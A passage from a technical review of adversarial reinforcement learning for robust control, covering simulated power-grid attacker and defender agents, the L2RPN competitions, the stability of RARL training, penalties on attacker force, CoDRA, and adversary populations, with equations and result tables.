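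The attacker gained coins in several rounds, and the defender's reward rose over training. The attacker exploited the combined effect of many generators and loads changing at once. The defender relied on particular generators and loads, and Veith and colleagues compare this to what an experienced operator would do.

The attacker learned to cause outages without knowledge of electricity, while a defender worked against it. ARL is useful for finding weaknesses because engineers can examine how each outage happened. Finding no attack is much weaker evidence that a grid is secure than finding one is that it is vulnerable. Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues (2023), in *ANALYSE*, warn of a "false sense of security" if the attacker has too few actions. Their software couples simulators of the power grid, its communication network and an energy market, so that a learning attacker can combine actions in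 all three.

The experiment says much less about how robust the defender became. Fischer and colleagues had set a demanding standard for a grid that favours its defender:

$$p(m_t) > p^f \quad \text{for all } t > t_0 \text{ and for every attacker.}$$

The grid's performance in state $m_t$ is $p(m_t)$, the failure threshold is $p^f$, and $t_0$ marks the end of an initial learning period. The coin experiment tests the defender only against attackers that learned alongside it, and even these caused outages. Veith and colleagues did not compare the defender with one trained alone, test it against a newly trained attacker, or measure separately how it handled accidents and fluctuating solar power. Without such tests, the defender's rising reward does not show that it became more robust.

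### An opponent that disconnects power lines

Grid operators have long followed the N-1 rule, under which the grid must keep working if it loses any one element, such as a line or a power plant. Checking the rule by simulating every possible loss over the coming hours takes a lot of computing time. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) look for agents that have learned in advance to keep the grid ready for a loss. The three researchers work at RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, and studied agents from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in simulated grid operation.

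The 2020 competitions used a grid with 59 power lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). An agent could connect and disconnect lines, rearrange connections inside substations and change the generators' output. In the robustness competition, the agent also faced an opponent that disconnected lines.

This opponent was not a trained policy. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It chose line $i$ with probability proportional to

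$$\rho_i / \alpha_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the current in the line as a share of its capacity and $\alpha_i$ is the usual value of that share. A line at 90 percent of capacity that usually runs at 60 percent gets a weight of 1.5, while one that always runs at 90 percent gets a weight of 1. The opponent therefore favours unusually loaded lines, whose loss is more dangerous, without always picking the busiest ones. But it never learns from the damage it causes. Omnes and colleagues didn't train an opponent because they would have needed reliable and varied agents to train it against.

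The limits on the opponent kept the task feasible. It could cause at most seven outages a week, for a total of 28 hours, and agents already had to cope with maintenance outages on the ten lines it could attack. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a much harsher opponent that can disconnect heavily loaded lines at every step. It treats these outages as a natural disaster, but notes that the opponent could be tuned to represent a physical or cyber attack.

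Omnes and colleagues ran four competition agents and two simple baselines both with and without the opponent. The scores were as follows.

| Agent | Competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | With opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | With opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
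| Reconnecting lines only | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Doing nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that completes the scenario scores 80, and savings in operating cost can raise the score to 100. The agent from the competition without an opponent lost two thirds of its score when the opponent appeared, while rl_agnet lost about a seventh.

These drops probably understate the damage, because an agent that does nothing is scored as zero in both columns even though it does worse under attack. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), such an agent on a smaller, 14-node grid survived 18 percent of the steps without an opponent and 4.3 percent with one.

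The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the opponent, since different teams built the agents in different ways. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one strong agent from the competition without an opponent isn't enough for a firm conclusion. The test with an opponent also used the kind of disturbance that the other three agents had prepared for.

### Preparing for an outage before it happens

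An agent can survive an outage by repairing the damage afterwards or by keeping the grid in a state where the outage does little harm. To measure only the second ability, Omnes and colleagues removed the opponent and simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, before the agent could react. A line scored $S = 1$ if its loss overloaded nothing, and 0 otherwise. They sorted the scores from worst to best and combined them as

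$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j S_{(j)}, \qquad w_j = e^{-\lambda (j-1)/9},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the worst fifth of the lines carry 95 percent of the total weight. With ten lines, the worst one then carries about 78 percent and the next about 17 percent. A grid with one dangerous line thus gets only 22 percent of the highest possible value, compared with 90 percent under a plain average and zero under a strict worst-case measure.

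rl_agnet had the highest average on almost all of the 24 one-week scenarios. Losing any one of the ten lines was also less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. Omnes and colleagues report this preventive behaviour, in which the agent kept the grid in safer configurations even when it was not under attack.

The other two agents from the competition with an opponent did only about as well as that baseline, despite their much higher competition scores. Omnes and colleagues think these agents relied mainly on correcting problems after an outage. So facing the same opponent did not reliably teach agents to prepare for outages, and something else about rl_agnet may have contributed to its result. In several scenarios with high demand, no agent stayed prepared for long. The measure also covered only the ten lines that the opponent could cut,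 so it doesn't show whether rl_agnet was ready to lose any of the other 49, or a power plant, as the full N-1 rule requires.

### Trained attackers and later competitions

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trains the attacker as well as the defender. The defender, the KAIST agent from the L2RPN competitions, trained for 100 epochs alone and then for another 100 against the attacker. It got through all ten evaluation episodes without a blackout, while every other version had at least one. A stronger attacker also produced a more robust defender. Ten episodes is a small sample, though, since an agent that caused a blackout in 10 percent of episodes would still get through ten without one about a third of the time.

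After this training, the KAIST agent also did better without an attacker, whereas the lunar lander of Leiva-Vélez and colleagues lost precision under mild disturbances. One possible reason is that handling a difficult grid scenario requires the same skills as withstanding an attack, such as relieving an overloaded line quickly. Training against the lander's attacker instead developed skills that a calm descent did not need.

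Agents kept improving on the 2020 competition tasks after the winners were announced. *PowRL* (2022) describes an agent that moved to the top of the leaderboard and was the only one to survive a scenario with one of the strongest attacks. It also used fewer actions than the other learning agents. But one scenario is little evidence of how often an agent would survive others like it.

Later competitions placed more emphasis on renewable energy and carbon emissions. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes an edition whose grid included storage and whose agents had to limit the extra emissions caused by relieving overloads. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists a tree search in the style of AlphaZero, a program for board games, as the leading method of 2022, and a combination of PPO and hand-written rules as that of the 2023 Delft edition. A tree search simulates the consequences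 of several actions before choosing one, so it can respond to an outage that its policy did not encounter in training, if its simulator is accurate. However, it uses more computing time during operation, which Omnes and colleagues wanted to save.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* tests some of its agents on a tenth of its 1,004 simulated operating periods, held out of training. This shows whether an agent copes with new patterns of supply and demand, but not whether it copes with new kinds of disturbance. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the L2RPN approach to grids where several agents share control, which is closer to how many real grids work.

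### A fallback for the defender

Veith's group in Oldenburg has meanwhile tried to limit the harm a learned defender can do when it fails. Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Game*, combine a learned policy with a simple voltage controller that follows the rule

$$q_{t+1} = [\,q_t - D(V_t - 1)\,]^+.$$

Here $V_t$ is the voltage and $q_t$ the reactive power, a component of alternating-current power that operators use to raise or lower voltage. $D$ sets the size of the correction, and the brackets limit the result to what the equipment can deliver. With $D = 0.5$, a voltage of 1.04 lowers $q$ by 0.02 at the next step.

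At each step, both the learned policy and the simple controller propose settings. A discriminator predicts the effect of each proposal with an internal model of the grid and keeps a running average of the predicted performance. It switches control to the learned policy only after that policy's predicted performance has been better for a while. The learned policy trains on both predictions and the actual outcome, so it gets three training examples per step instead of one.

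In a simulation of 5,760 steps, the combined agent violated no grid rules even during training, whereas an agent without the fallback caused violations while it explored. But the simulation had no attacker, and Veith and colleagues left tests with adversarial agents to later work. Such tests matter because the discriminator evaluates both proposals with its own model, so it may choose the wrong policy if an attacker changes something the model leaves out.

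The group also wants engineers to be able to inspect what the defender has learned. *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* (Logemann and Veith, 2024) converts a policy network into a decision tree, a sequence of threshold tests on the sensor readings that ends in an action. According to the University of Oldenburg, the group applied this to a street in Vienna where many residents charge electric cars around the same time. The attacker learned to use this pattern against the grid, the defender developed a response, and the researchers used the tree to check that the response made sense. The agent can also compare its current decisions with earlier trees and retrain on old cases it has forgotten.

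The University of Oldenburg group warns on its page, *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, that simulation alone cannot show whether an agent has learned a sensible strategy or was merely lucky in its tests. Veith considers field tests on real grids hardly feasible at present, and his group is discussing other uses for the system, such as crisis prevention.

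## Keeping the attacker harmful but beatable

A fixed limit on the attacker was enough to keep the 2020 power-grid competitions feasible. It works less well for an attacker that learns, because as the attacker improves, it does more harm within the same limit. If the attacker improves much faster than the defender, the defender may stop learning.

### Why the attacker learns faster

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that unstable machines and machines with fewer motors than joints are easier to destabilize than to stabilize. In a double pendulum, for example, a cart carries a pole with a second pole hinged to its top. The attacker only has to push the upper pole the way it is already leaning, while the defender has to balance both poles with the cart's single motor.

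The effect shows up even with one number. Suppose a machine's distance $x$ from its target grows by 20 percent per step on its own:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \quad |w_t| \le 0.5.$$

Without an attacker, a defender using its full strength can bring the machine back from any distance below 5. An attacker that always pushes outward cancels half of that strength, so the limit drops to 2.5. If the machine starts at 1 and the untrained defender does nothing, it takes nine steps to pass 5 without the attacker. With the attacker, it moves from 1 to 1.7 to 2.54, passing 2.5 in two steps. After that, no command can bring the machine back, and the defender learns little from anything it tries.

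The attacker only has to learn which side of the target the machine is on, and this gets easier the more slowly the defender improves. As the attacker gets better at it, runs end sooner and training stalls, as it did for Wu and colleagues' walking robot.

If the attacker could push with a force of 1, the defender could not bring the machine back from even a short distance. If the attacker's force were limited to 0.01, the point of no return would move only from 5 to 4.95. Almost any policy that worked without the attacker would also work with it, so training against it would add little to ordinary training.

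The useful range between these extremes depends on the machine. If the factor in the equation were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the machine would drift back by itself and have no point of no return. Zhai and colleagues trained RARL defenders against attackers with force limits from 1.3 to 5.8, then tested the defenders on robots with altered masses. On the single and double pendulums, performance fell rapidly once the limit passed a certain value. On a simulated running robot, which is much harder to upset, the limit made no significant difference. Results on the one-legged hopper fluctuated. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a higher limit doesn't always produce a more harmful attacker, because forward pushes are more likely than backward ones to make the hopper fail.

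### When alternating updates destabilise a linear system

Training can fail even if both sides know their exact gradients and never have to estimate anything from trajectories. Zhang and colleagues show this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the attacker pays a price for pushing. With some signs reversed for readability, their example is

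$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t + 0.15\,w_t,$$

and each step adds $x^2 + u^2 - 2.07\,w^2$ to the total that the defender minimises and the attacker maximises. The defender plays $u = kx$ and the attacker $w = \ell x$, so each step multiplies the distance by

$$m = 2.7 - 0.45k + 0.15\ell.$$

The system is stable if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from $x = 1$, the total is then

$$\frac{1 + k^2 - 2.07\,\ell^2}{1 - m^2}.$$

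The equilibrium is at $k = 5.50$ and $\ell = 0.88$. Without an attacker, the system is stable for any $k$ between 3.78 and 8.22, including $k = 4.6$. But if the defender starts at $k = 4.6$ and stays fixed while the attacker learns, the total climbs from 37 at $\ell = 0$ to 51 at $\ell = 1$, 103 at $\ell = 2$ and over 500 at $\ell = 2.4$. It has no maximum, because near $\ell = 2.47$ the distance stops shrinking while the cost added at each step still exceeds the attacker's penalty. The attacker therefore has no best reply, and an attacker that follows its gradient destabilises the system. Zhang and colleagues observed this even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

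In the one-dimensional cart game, no defender could keep the worst-case total finite if the penalty on the attacker was below a critical value. Each defender also has its own critical penalty, which is at least as high. It is 3.64 at $k = 4.6$ and 1.17 at the equilibrium gain, while the actual penalty is 2.07. At that penalty, only defenders with $k$ between about 4.95 and 6.66 can withstand every attacker. Zhang and colleagues call such defenders robustly stabilising.

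Training that starts inside this range can still fail if each side learns for too long at a time. At $k = 6.6$, the attacker has a best reply, $\ell = -2.56$. The defender overshoots the target at each step, and the attacker pushes it further past. RARL then holds the attacker fixed while the defender learns. The defender's total changes with its gain as follows.

| Defender's gain $k$ | 6.6 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
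|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total against the frozen attacker | 54 | 12 | 4.6 | −0.8 | −54 |

The defender's total has no minimum, and at $k = 2.92$ the system becomes unstable. The frozen attacker keeps pushing in proportion to the distance, and its penalty for each push is subtracted from the defender's total. Once $k$ falls below 3.55, this penalty exceeds the defender's loss at each step, so the defender can lower its total by letting the distance grow. An attacker that was still learning would stop making such wasteful pushes.

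Zhang and colleagues prevent both failures by requiring the defender to be robustly stabilising from the start and by updating the two players in a fixed order. The attacker learns until it has found its best reply, the defender takes one gradient step, and the attacker starts again from zero. They prove that if the defender's steps are small enough, it remains robustly stabilising throughout and approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps.

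In simulations, schedules that needed less computation often worked too. If the defender was robustly stabilising at the start, the two sides could usually take single steps in turn or even simultaneously. But training sometimes failed from such a start when the attacker took several steps for each defender step without finishing its optimisation, so training the attacker a bit more isn't automatically safer.

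To find a suitable starting gain, Zhang and colleagues use the H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly a controlled system amplifies disturbances. When the norm includes the penalty on the attacker, a stable defender is robustly stabilising exactly when the norm is below 1. Their program evaluates the norm at slightly higher and lower gains and moves towards whichever gives the smaller norm. Starting from $k = 4.6$, it soon brought the norm below 1, and alternating single steps then converged quickly to the equilibrium.

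This result also matters for training in stages, where the defender first learns alone, as the lunar lander did. In the example, a defender that finished learning alone would reach $k = 5.20$, inside the safe range. One that stopped at $k = 4.6$ would already be stable but would fail as soon as the attacker began to learn.

One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The original RARL limits the attacker's force instead of penalizing it, so the defender cannot gain reward from the attacker's penalties. But the limit doesn't stop the attacker from overwhelming a weak defender. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (2021) studies convergence for agents that learn with a critic, again in the linear quadratic case.

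### A constraint on harm relative to disturbance

For machines that are not linear, Zhai and colleagues borrow a condition from H-infinity control. It uses a function $F(s) \ge 0$ that works like an energy store, with a level for every state of the machine. On average, each step has to satisfy

$$F(s') - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \|w\| - \|r\|\right),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $w$ the disturbance, $r$ the signal that the designer wants to protect from disturbances, and $\lambda$ a constant. The level can rise only by what the disturbance puts in, less what comes out through $r$. Adding up the inequality over a whole run gives

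$$\sum \|r\| \;\le\; \lambda^2 \sum \|w\| + 2F(s_0),$$

so small disturbances cannot have unlimited effects.

Both agents receive a penalty for violating this condition. The penalty gives the defender a reason beyond its reward to keep the machine stable. It also discourages the attacker from moves that raise $F$ a lot with little disturbance, such as tipping a pole that is already about to fall. It doesn't discourage strong pushes in themselves, and a strong push with little effect can even reduce the penalty.

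The guarantee does not apply to the trained agents, so the method has to be judged by its test results. Control engineers apply the condition to an error that should stay small, but Zhai and colleagues set $r$ to the agent's reward, which the defender tries to make large. They also train a neural network to represent $F$, using estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. These estimates can be negative, but the theorem requires $F$ to be nonnegative.

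Zhai and colleagues trained agents on robots with normal masses, then scaled the masses of two body parts independently to between 0.1 and 1.9 times normal, in 100 combinations. The table gives the average number of combinations in which an agent failed less than 2 percent of the time.

| Training method | Single pendulum | Double pendulum | Running robot | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an attacker | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
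| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Attacker mixed into the commands | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization over the test masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

Training with the constraint worked better than RARL in all four tasks, most clearly on the hopper. On the double pendulum, domain randomization did worse than ordinary training, even though its training included the test masses. Zhai and colleagues suggest that random masses can make the pendulum top-heavy and very hard to stabilise, so a defender can face conditions too hard to learn from even without an attacker. When they raised the attacker's force limit, the constrained defenders on both pendulums withstood stronger attackers than the RARL defenders.

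A policy trained with the constraint was also copied onto a real quadrotor, which it flew through two racing gates with payloads of up to 99 grams. It followed the commanded pitch and roll rates more closely than a conventional controller but did somewhat worse on yaw. No RARL policy was flown on the real quadrotor, so the flights don't show how much the constraint contributed.

### An adjustable price on force

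A simpler way to restrain the attacker is to charge it for force, as in H-infinity control, but the designer then has to find the right price. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, let the program adjust it. The cost of each step is

$$c = \tilde{c} - \eta^2 \|w\|^2,$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the defender's ordinary cost and $\eta^2$ the price. The program keeps a running estimate $J$ of the total future cost and updates

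$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta J$$

with a small $\beta$. When the attacker causes more cost than it pays for, $J$ is positive and the price rises. When it pays too much, the price falls. If this settles at $J = 0$, then $\eta^2$ equals the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's squared force.

This rule has a weakness when the defender's cost can be negative. In Lee and Lee's test task, a simulated quadrotor follows a moving target and receives a bonus for every step. A good flight therefore has a negative total cost, which makes $J$ negative whatever the attacker does, so the rule keeps lowering $\eta$.

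Lee and Lee tested the quadrotor on three paths in random winds. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, their controller stayed within about 0.22 metres of the target on average. The most accurate alternative, trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored data, was off by about 0.36 metres. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, the DDPG controller was more accurate, with an error of about 0.12 metres compared with about 0.17 metres for theirs.

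The four alternatives trained without an attacker, in random disturbances of at most 5 metres per second. Lee and Lee had tried stronger disturbances, but none of the four algorithms learned a usable policy in them. The comparison therefore favours the new method in strong winds. It also includes neither RARL nor a version with a fixed penalty, so it can't show what adjusting the penalty adds.

### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

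The amount of disturbance a defender can handle also changes within a run. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from large disturbances, but on the bridge the same disturbances make crossing practically impossible, however long it trains. If disturbances were always kept small enough for the bridge, the agent would learn very little elsewhere.

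They therefore tie the limit to the reward that the agent can still obtain. Let $Q_{\text{free}}$ be the best return available from the current state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best return available against the strongest attack. An attack is permissible if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

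With $Q_{\text{free}} = 100$, $Q_{\text{worst}} = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68 under attack. On the bridge, only a small disturbance meets this requirement.

These best returns are not known exactly, so a critic estimates them for a slightly outdated copy of the defender. At each step, the program compares 40 attack sizes and picks the largest that satisfies the condition according to the critic's estimates. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that value but occasionally above it, so that the critic's training data also includes stronger attacks. A separate method chooses the direction of the disturbance.

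In a small grid world with known rules, planning against the strongest attacks made an agent avoid the route to its goal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent took attacks into account but still reached the goal.

Schott and colleagues then trained a simulated running robot for another 30 million steps while an attacker falsified its observations. Agents that always faced one size of disturbance did well at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random made agents robust over a wider range. Agents trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns than both groups at every size of disturbance and with no disturbance.

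These results come from three training runs per setting on a single robot, and Schott and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the maximum attack size after comparing several values. They leave to later work the testing of learned agents against attacks on the machine's motion, such as pushes. The difficulty with unstable machines that Zhai and colleagues describe involves such pushes, so nobody yet knows whether the method would solve it.

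*LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) also adjusts the attacker automatically, but uses a different measure. The robot learns a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and the attacker looks for disturbances that make those predictions worse. The program compares predictions made with and without knowledge of the disturbance, and restrains the attacker if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. In simulation, the disturbances stayed weak while the robot performed badly and grew as it improved. With this method, a real four-legged robot learned from less than two hours of data, without a simulator, to adapt its gait to outside forces. A fully adversarial attacker would have carried a high risk of making the robot malfunction.

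### Cost divided by force

In *Taming the Adversary*, their 2026 paper, Lee and Lee drop the price and use a ratio. Their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), has the objective

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\right]},$$

where $c_t$ is the defender's cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The defender minimises $J$ and the attacker maximises it. Taking the logarithm does not change which policies are best, but it turns the ratio into a difference, $\ln J_1 - \ln J_2$. With $\theta$ for the defender's weights and $\phi$ for the attacker's, the gradients are

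$$\nabla_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1}, \qquad \nabla_\phi = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

The attacker thus gains from a harder push only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than the squared force. If a harder push would raise the cost by 10 percent and the squared force by 25 percent, the attacker does better by pushing less. Doubling every push quadruples $J_2$, so it helps the attacker only if the cost more than quadruples, as it may when the extra force topples the pole.

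The defender's gradient is the ordinary one divided by $J_1$, which changes only the length of the step. The defender also affects $J_2$, because the attacker pushes harder in some states than in others and the defender influences which states occur. Lee and Lee leave this effect out of the gradient. This approximation is useful because otherwise the defender could improve its score by steering into states where the attacker pushes hard. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the defender destabilised the system for a similar reason. Lee and Lee's 2025 method still allows this in principle, since its defender learns from a cost that subtracts the attacker's penalty.

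The pure ratio also rewards an attacker for barely pushing. Weak pushes bring $J_2$ close to zero, while $J_1$ stays positive because the machine never starts exactly at its target, so the ratio becomes very large. In practice the program adds 1 to both denominators in the gradients, which removes this incentive. Lee and Lee say CoDRA needs no parameter to balance cost against force, but when $J_2$ is small compared with 1, the added 1 acts much like a fixed penalty on force, and its effect depends on the units of force.

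### Results on two pendulums

Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with six other methods on simulated single and double pendulums. The six were plain DDPG, domain randomization of the masses, RARL, Tessler and colleagues' two attacks on the commands, and training with a random force on the pole. All seven methods are based on DDPG, and Lee and Lee trained each one 20 times on each task for 100,000 steps. They then tested the methods without the attacker, either applying a constant sideways force or changing the masses without applying any force.

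On the double pendulum, a run ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip falls too low. During training, the attacker could push with a force of up to 5. The average costs in the force tests were as follows:

| Constant test force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8 percent of test runs, while plain DDPG, domain randomization, RARL and the two command attacks had fall rates between 54 and 100 percent. The differences up to this force are large compared with the variation between training runs. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 78 percent of runs, too often for the controller to be much use, and the other five methods had fall rates between 87 and 100 percent. The difference in cost between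 CoDRA and RARL is only marginally significant at this force.

The first row is more surprising because plain DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's on the undisturbed task, which is exactly what DDPG trained on. DDPG had evidently not learned to balance the double pendulum well in 100,000 steps, so some of CoDRA's advantage may come from learning the basic task better, which would help at every force.

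Lee and Lee also tested each link at half, normal and double mass, which gives nine combinations. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of them. But when the lower link was light and the upper one heavy, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the method in which the attacker sometimes replaces the command. CoDRA's average cost over all nine combinations was 0.89, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 1.28 of random-force training.

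On the single pendulum, where a fall does not end the run, the attacker's limit was 2.5. CoDRA was not the best method by any of the three measures below.

| Method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Attacker sometimes replaces the command | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
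| Attacker mixed into the command | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Results varied so much between training runs that CoDRA does not differ significantly from the best method in the first two columns. Its cost without disturbances, for instance, averaged 1.91 with a standard deviation of 3.92. Since the cost cannot be negative, a few bad runs must account for much of that average. Domain randomization did best on altered masses, which its training included, but worst against the constant force.

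Random-force training tests whether the attacker has to learn. On the double pendulum it was the best of the six alternatives in most conditions, so a good part of the improvement over plain DDPG doesn't require a learning attacker. But at a force of 2, CoDRA had less than a quarter of the cost of random-force training. On the single pendulum, random-force training did better than CoDRA without a disturbance but worse under the strongest force and in the worst combination of masses. The random force was also not matched in strength to the attacker, since it had a standard deviation of 3 on both tasks and so exceeded the attacker's limit of 2.5 on the single pendulum in about 40 percent of steps.

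Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained attacker would do the most damage to training. This fits the results, but the two tasks also differ in the number of links, the force limit and what happens after a fall, and any of these differences could explain why CoDRA did so much better on one of them. They leave the reason to future work. A simple first test would be to train on the single pendulum with runs that end at a fall.

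## Overfitting to one attacker and training against several

Limiting an attacker's strength keeps training going, but the defender still encounters only the disturbances that this attacker produces. It can overfit to the attacker, learning to cancel those disturbances while remaining vulnerable to others of the same size.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, it still leans and may lose its balance, and a wind from the south would topple it even faster.

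Adding ordinary randomness to the attacker doesn't help much. Most attackers draw each push from a normal distribution. If the distribution is narrow, the robot can lean against the average push. If it is wide, the pushes keep changing direction and mostly cancel. A hundred independent pushes of size 1 typically add up to about 10, while a steady wind of the same strength adds up to 100. Either way, the robot doesn't learn that a strong wind may blow from one side for a whole run, or that it can't know which side in advance.

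Leiva-Vélez and colleagues suspect overfitting of this kind in their lunar lander, which lost precision under mild disturbances.

### A game with no equilibrium in single policies

Suppose the robot can only lean north or lean south, and earns the following returns.

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |

No cell is an equilibrium. The attacker can gain by changing the wind where the return is 10, and the robot can gain by changing its lean where it is 0, so two players who respond to each other in turn cycle through the cells forever. But if each picks a side at random at the start of every run, the average return is 5 whatever the other does, and neither can gain by changing. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture of policies, in which each player draws one policy and keeps it for the whole run.

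The robot could also walk slowly with its feet wide apart, for a return of 7 in either wind. This is its best reply to an attacker that picks the side at random, because leaning then averages only 5. But leaning earns 10 against a wind that always comes from the same side, so a defender that trains against one predictable attacker has no reason to adopt the wide stance, even though the stance guarantees 7 and leaning can earn 0. In this game, the defender can settle on a single policy only if the attacker mixes between the two sides.

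Vinitsky and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{p} \min_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p,\; \phi \sim q}\,[\,h(\theta, \phi)\,],$$

where $h(\theta,\phi)$ is the expected return of defender $\theta$ against attacker $\phi$, and $p$ and $q$ are probability distributions over policies. RARL and most later methods look for a single $\theta$ and a single $\phi$ instead, even though the game may have no equilibrium of that kind.

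### Drawing an attacker for each run

Vinitsky and colleagues train the defender against a population of attackers. Their method, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), works as follows.

1. Give the defender and each of $n$ attackers random starting weights.
2. At the start of each run, draw one attacker, each with probability $1/n$. It disturbs the whole run.
3. After a batch of runs, update each attacker using only the runs in which it took part.
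4. Update the defender using all the runs, and go back to step 2.

In the wind example, if the robot leans north, any attacker that tries a southerly wind earns a large reward. Once some attackers blow from each side, leaning no longer helps the robot. RAP does not reward the attackers for differing from one another, so it relies on their random starting weights and the randomness of their data to make them learn different attacks.

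In principle, the population has the same objective as a single attacker. For a given defender, the average return is lowest when every attacker is as harmful as possible, and $n$ copies of the worst attacker achieve that. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why RAP works. The population may approximate a mixture, or having more attackers may only make it more likely that one of them is strong.

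### Results on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant

In the experiments, the attackers can shift motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped attackers between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Defenders trained against one attacker had high returns against it but very low returns against attackers from other runs. Defenders trained against three attackers did well whichever ones they faced.

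This could also mean that the attackers in the populations were weak, so Vinitsky and colleagues removed the attacker and tested the defenders on robots with altered bodies. One set of tests, which they also used to choose the training settings, varied torso mass and overall friction. The other set had eight new combinations, in which some parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. The table gives average returns over ten training runs for the one-legged Hopper, the running robot HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

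| Robot and test | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, new combinations | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, new combinations | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
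| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, new combinations | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. A single attacker made almost no difference in the mass and friction tests, and on Hopper the average fell slightly. Pinto and colleagues had found clearer benefits from one attacker with RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this is because Pinto's team had carefully chosen the points where the attacker could push.

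Hopper's average of 1,598 combines two very different results. In five of the eight new combinations, the defender trained against three attackers scored about 2,100 to 2,200, compared with about 1,600 for domain randomization. In the other three, the defender scored about 600, hardly more than ordinary training, while domain randomization scored about 1,700. A designer who cares about the worst case would choose domain randomization here.

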